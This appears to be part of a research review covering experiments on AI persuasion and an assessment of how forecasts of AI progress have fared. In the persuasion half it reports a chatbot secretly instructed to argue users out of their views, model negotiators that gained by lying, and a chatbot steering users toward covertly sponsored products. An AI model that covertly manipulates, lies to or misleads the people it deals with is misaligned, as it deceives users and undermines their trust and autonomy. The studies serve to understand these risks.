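The shortage of training conversations with known outcomes has proved a smaller obstacle than it seemed, because researchers can create such conversations themselves. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations with measured changes of opinion to train a second model, which chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

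### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most experiments last minutes, but complex persuasion often takes months. So Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot, with web search and voice, and got 3,160 registered American voters to use it as an everyday assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. For eight weeks, this version was meant to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

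| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

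The 21 points are a share of people, while Hackenburg's 13.9 is an average movement along a scale, so the two figures aren't comparable. A five-point scale has four steps, so a movement of 0.49 steps is about 12% of the scale's length. On that basis, the two teams found nearly the same effect for one open conversation, on different continents and with different issues.

The hidden argument failed partly because users seldom encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the chance of hearing at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of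 the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the gap.

A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a discussion, and its effect also had time to fade. Among people whose conversations gave the topic a chance to come up in the last day before the survey, the estimated effect on those who received the remark was 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's choice of what to talk about determined whether they were in this group. In the policy experiments, AI's effect fell by about 85% over several months. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion, about 3 would remain.

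The experiment found no evidence that the persuasive arguments had a cumulative effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard 1.9 arguments on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest openings, but the first group was no more persuaded. However, a difference of about one argument is too small to show what fifty long discussions would do.

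Velez and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a company would struggle to change its users' views secretly with such a restrained instruction. Users even noticed it slightly, rating the chatbot as more biased and saying they were less willing to keep using it. The result is much weaker evidence about sustained persuasion, because the chatbot had instructions to mention its subject at most once in a conversation and move on. A good negotiator returns to the same disagreement, remembers the last objection and tries something else.

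Two other long experiments leave the same gap because they compare versions of AI with one another. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought advice from a model every day for five days. Several changes in how they related to the model came mainly from repeated use rather than from the information it had about them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with models that showed different degrees of relationship-seeking behavior. No published trial appears to have compared AI with a skilled person at open persuasion over months.

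### Opponents, bargaining partners and groups

Election campaigns come closer to contested persuasion because voters keep hearing from the other side. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. That is far less than the effects on policy opinions, as one would expect when people have already chosen a side, but more than a typical advertisement achieves. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Neither comparison included a human opponent answering the model in the same conversation.

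In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 bargained with students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The researchers measured each side's share of the "pie", the total gain from agreeing instead of walking away. For example, if a seller would accept as little as $100,000 for a property and a buyer would pay up to $120,000, the pie is $20,000. A price of $108,000 gives the seller 40% of it and the buyer 60%.

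GPT-5 took 60.3% on average when the only issue was the price of a property. It always bought and the students always sold, so some of its lead may have come from the role. In negotiations over a job offer, which had several issues to trade off and randomly assigned roles, the students took 53.8%. That analysis included only 40 negotiations, so the difference could easily be chance.

These are strong results for a model now more than a year old, but the talks lasted at most six rounds and nobody faced the same partner twice. In matches between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. Lying could hurt a diplomat or a supplier far more than it helps once the other side finds out. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), earlier research found that people could exploit model negotiators simply by persisting.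 A business or government would have to fix that weakness before relying on a model negotiator in a long dispute.

The evidence from settings with several parties is weaker still. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the middle version of the game, AI groups achieved 62% of the possible gains and human groups 59%. No group included both AI and human players, so no AI had to persuade a person, and players made offers without arguing for them. The study also used models from 2024.

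In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan joined chats where one AI agent tried to persuade them and another raised counter-arguments. The study tests whether people follow a companion's example, but the experimenters controlled both agents, so neither had interests of its own. Altman's doubt that GPT-6 could replace experts on how another country does business therefore remains largely untested.

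### Customers, debtors and trust

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people each chose a free e-book from a selection in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. On an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot argued for them. With the chatbot, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book when the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books. The study gives some evidence about persuasion that costs the listener money, although the books were free and no human seller took part.

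In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial that did include human sellers, though his company makes the AI agent that was tested. On 20 websites, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with the agent went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with the site's own staff. The agent introduced itself as an AI, so any visitors who disliked talking to one could decline to chat, and the comparison would leave them out. Tannenbaum also cites an earlier benchmark in which the best models matched junior and intermediate salespeople, but not experts.

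People have done better than AI at collecting debts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers. After a month, the AI callers had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. In a separate randomised experiment, borrowers who first heard from an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who first heard from a person. Those who did promise were also less likely to keep their word. Human callers took over from the AI on the sixth day, but the lender never fully made up the loss.

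The lender used voice software from around 2021, and a current model would hold a better conversation. But fluency may not solve the whole problem. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and may feel less shame about breaking one. If so, that would support the argument that a persuader sometimes needs to be someone the listener can owe something to.

Whether people mind that a persuader is an AI seems to depend on what they are being persuaded of. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient staff did, but disclosing at the start of the call that they were AI cut their success by about 80%. By contrast, Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which written policy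 arguments were just as persuasive with an AI label as with the name of a human expert. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from AI.

The audience's distrust is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to fail at changing opinions, but it may still matter when people have to pay or commit themselves. The loan experiment is old, and people have since become much more used to chatbots. The donation experiment can't show whether distrust matters, because the participants who gave money to Save the Children did not know whether a person or a machine had asked them.

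## How wrong the forecasts were, and why

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050. AI solved one in 2026, about 24 years before that date. That gap alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, because even odds by 2050 still leave some chance of a solution by 2026.

### What one early arrival can show

The ESPAI forecast for the open problem reached 50% after 27 years. On an exponential curve with that median, the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/27), or about 7% for three years. The published forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) suggests that an exponential is a fair guide to the early years. With HLMI's 24-year median, the curve gives 11% by 2027, 21% by 2031 and 92% by 2110. Grace and colleagues and Adamczewski report an actual aggregate forecast of 10%, 20% and 80% for those years.

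Suppose a reader in 2023 thought there was a 5% chance that a much bolder view was right, namely that AI had a 50% chance of solving such a problem within three years. A solution is nearly seven times as likely if the bolder view is right, so when one arrives, the reader's confidence in it should rise from 5% to about 26%. A second, independent surprise of the same size would raise that confidence to about 71%.

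AI has probably reached four of the survey's five research tasks, leaving aside the one about a virtual world.

| Task | Years to even odds | Chance within three years, on an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 16% |
| Write one | 19 | 10% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 22 | 9% |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 27 | 7% |

If the four tasks were independent, the chance of AI doing all of them this soon would be about one in 9,000. Without the theorem task, whose full wording AI has only partly met, the chance would be about one in 800. But the successes clearly share a cause, since the same general-purpose models do all the tasks. If AI always became able to do all four at the same time, four early successes would be no more surprising than one. The real chance is somewhere in between, so the forecasts look wrong, though by much less than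 one in 9,000 suggests.

The full questions, which Grace and colleagues print in an appendix, differ from the short names in ways that affect scoring. In the open-problem task, the system gets a list of problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't count, but the Aaronson–Ambainis run seems to qualify. The paper-writing task supplies the research question in a sentence and asks for a paper that a leading conference could accept, so it is closer to solving a posed problem than to choosing one. The seven-year gap between the forecasts for replicating a paper and writing one is therefore poor evidence of how long respondents expected originality to take.

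It is also too soon to count early and late arrivals fairly. All five dates fall in 2035 or later, so in 2026 a task can be early or pending but can't be late. The same problem affects Alexander's well-known review of the first two surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the 2016 milestones he could judge, six had arrived earlier than the median answer and six later, as you'd expect from good forecasts. For the 2022 survey he counted nine early and none late, but he was writing before 2024, the earliest median date in that round, so none could have been late yet.

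His other figure is more damaging, because respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Well-calibrated forecasts of 32 milestones should produce about three such surprises.

### How the groups compared

Todd scored four groups' forecasts for the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

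| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
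| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were well above the average of every group on the panel, but still much too low. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". His median revenue forecast for all the leading developers, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

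However, he chose which forecasts to compare, and a different selection might have produced a smaller error. AI companies compete directly on most of the measures he used. The conclusion also supports a view he had already argued for in March 2025, that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

A 2022 tournament is better evidence because the organisers fixed the questions years before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts by 169 experts and superforecasters on 38 questions, four of which were about AI benchmarks or contests.

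| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' 24.6%, which fits Todd's ranking. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects, so superforecasters seem to have had a particular problem with AI. The ranking may not last, since by spring 2026 the superforecasters' predicted date for eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'. Some individuals were also nearly right, which group medians don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late 2025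 a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%.

Some forecasts proved too low almost at once. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *how 2025 ai forecasts fared so far*, that score already beat the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

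Even forecasters who had seen all this underestimated AI's chances of solving a prize problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

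### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters expected too much, including the AI Futures Project, whose detailed scenario *AI 2027* has AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which something due after a year takes about eighteen months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90%. Revenue, however, ran ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

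Some public figures' forecasts have been further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September it had settled five and counted four of those as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The tracker is small and anonymous, and it picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so its failure rate can't be applied to forecasters in general. Hinton's miss does show that an expert can expect AI to replace a job several years too early, even when the field as a whole expects advances in AI research abilities too late.

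The surveyed researchers also expected AI to master some everyday tasks too early. In 2016 their median dates were 2020 for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds and about 2021 for folding laundry as well as the best humans. AI had done neither when Alexander checked, although respondents had been 90% sure about Angry Birds. In 2022 a mostly new group of respondents again expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it achieved anything else on the list.

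Todd adds that most forecasters, like him, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is compatible with the errors about research, since a model can prove a theorem long before many firms have reorganised their work around it. Experts therefore underestimated what models can do but, so far, not their effect on the economy.

### Why so many people expected too little

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts for capturing carbon dioxide from the air were at least thirty times too high.

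Todd blames his own early misses partly on the trend he used. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster one continued.

The LEAP answers about METR's benchmark fit this explanation well. Some panelists had inferred that the task length was growing four- to tenfold a year, which would have taken it from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to between 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of December. All three groups' medians were 3.5 hours or less, so most panelists expected growth to slow. Yet within three weeks a new model reached 3.1 hours.

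A misread trend can't explain the errors in the 2022 survey, though, because the survey came before the speed-up. Respondents predicted that AI wouldn't play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although the judges ruled that an AI had reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached another five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Many respondents evidently didn't know what AI could already do outside their own area.

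Todd's second explanation is that he had not fully appreciated that a jump in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is easier to think in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model starts with a score of 2% and the odds double with each new generation.

| Generations later | If the odds double each time | If the score gains 2 points each time |
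|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |

After one generation, nobody could tell the two patterns apart, so a cautious forecaster might well draw the straight line. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this and for the trend. He made only a handful of forecasts and made both corrections at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Neither correction helps much with forecasts about a famous conjecture, because there is no score to extrapolate.

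For mathematics, a better explanation is that forecasters expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and solving problems without them. Todd expected one, and the ESPAI respondents put at least twelve years between winning the Putnam contest and proving publishable theorems. The actual gap was closer to one year. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, models still struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top experts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026 they had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, such as the unit distance result.

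People outside mathematics also held this assumption. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to doubt language models could forecast world events well, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He changed his mind when the models began solving important open problems.

Forecasters may still have been right that a gap exists but wrong about where it lies. The mathematicians whom Epoch AI consulted thought that AI had so far relied on existing ideas, often used in unexpected ways, and that inventing a technique was the real test. The autumn's results have made even that view less certain. A gap also can't fully explain the forecasters' errors, because they predicted too late a date even for problems with known answers and then added too long a delay for novel ones.

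Judging tasks by how hard people find them probably misled the survey respondents too. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that machines often do well at things adults find hard and badly at things a toddler can do. Folding laundry looks easy and a Millennium Prize problem looks nearly impossible, so respondents expected AI to fold laundry sooner. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach milestones and the actual order, though AI had reached few of them by then. This explanation has exceptions too. Respondents gave a late date to wiring a house, which thousands of electricians do every day, and early dates to the Putnam contest and a bestselling novel, which hardly anyone can manage.

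Alexander himself thinks many of the experts had no real model of AI progress and gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable, such as a few for tasks that looked easy and about fifty for very hard ones. If so, their predicted dates should move about a year later with each year that passes. The median date moved half that much, three years later in the six years between the first two surveys. For the open problem, respondents in October 2023 gave a date of 2050, 27 years away. Todd reports that those in December 2024 gave a date of about 2054, roughly 29 years away, although the models had improved a great deal in between.

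Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022, late 2024, 2025 and the summer of 2026, each time after seeing the previous results. That looks much more like a habit than bad luck. Alexander says some forecasting experts don't agree that there is anything to explain. They have a case, because one unexpected speed-up in AI progress would make every forecast that depended on its pace fail together, and the many failures would amount to one piece of bad luck. But a single surprise should affect only the forecasts people made before it, not the later ones.

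### Why the persuasion judgements can hardly be scored

Nobody can produce a similar table for persuasion, because scoring a forecast requires a date and an agreed result that counts as success, and most expert statements about persuasion have neither. Frey and Osborne's probabilities have no year, and the looser period they gave for socially demanding work runs until 2033. They were also forecasting whole jobs, and an AI that beats champion debaters in a fifteen-minute chat has not replaced a mediator.

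In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 79% of the AI researchers surveyed considered the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends a "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. Only false information worried more of them. With that level of concern, they can't have thought AI was incapable of influencing people. But it doesn't show how likely they thought manipulation was, and AI could manipulate public opinion with large numbers of fake posts without being good at persuading any particular person.

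The closest dated forecast, for retail salespeople, is too vague to help, because almost any outcome in the next seventeen years would fit it. Adamczewski shows that respondents asked how likely full automation of that job was by 2043 gave a median of 50%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 30% to 90%. Google DeepMind commissioned forecasts with dates and thresholds for its persuasion tests, but most of those dates are still to come.

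A scorable question about persuasion could be when AI mediators will settle commercial disputes as often as professionals do, in randomly assigned cases, with the agreements still holding after six months. The published surveys of experts don't appear to include any question like this, so anyone who says experts were decades off about persuasion has to guess what date they would have given.

### How forecasters have changed their dates

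LEAP's panelists had revised their views only modestly by spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Even assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert saw only a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. The panelists made these forecasts before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

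That report led the AI Futures Project to forecast much earlier dates. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

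The forecasters changed their minds because METR's figures implied that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance by November. The group had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, then underestimated it for autumn 2026. They tried several ways of working out the implications.

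| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's contribution to software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
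| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them start from METR's estimate or from reports by Anthropic and its staff, so an error in either source would move several dates together. The four early milestones are weaker evidence for the same reason. METR's estimate also had a wide range and left out messy tasks. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their earlier model but reached no strong conclusion. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made some errors, though probably none that would change the overall picture.

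Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He points out that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast date a long way, and that past observations are noisy. That is a good reason for wide ranges, and it applies equally to people who expect such a system in the 2040s. He also complains that the report shouldn't have been news, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same speed-up for months.

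More thorough sceptics can point to the AI Futures Project's record. In February the project found that progress was slower than in its scenario, but by November it thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that changes so much in nine months may change back. Sceptics could also say that extending a recent jump is the opposite of Todd's mistake in early 2025, and could be just as serious if the jump turns out to be temporary. But they, or people who argued as they do, have lost most of the bets on AI's abilities that have come due since 2022. The next one will be settled soon. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if 2028 ended with neither anything close to a superhuman AI researcher nor a deliberate slowdown.
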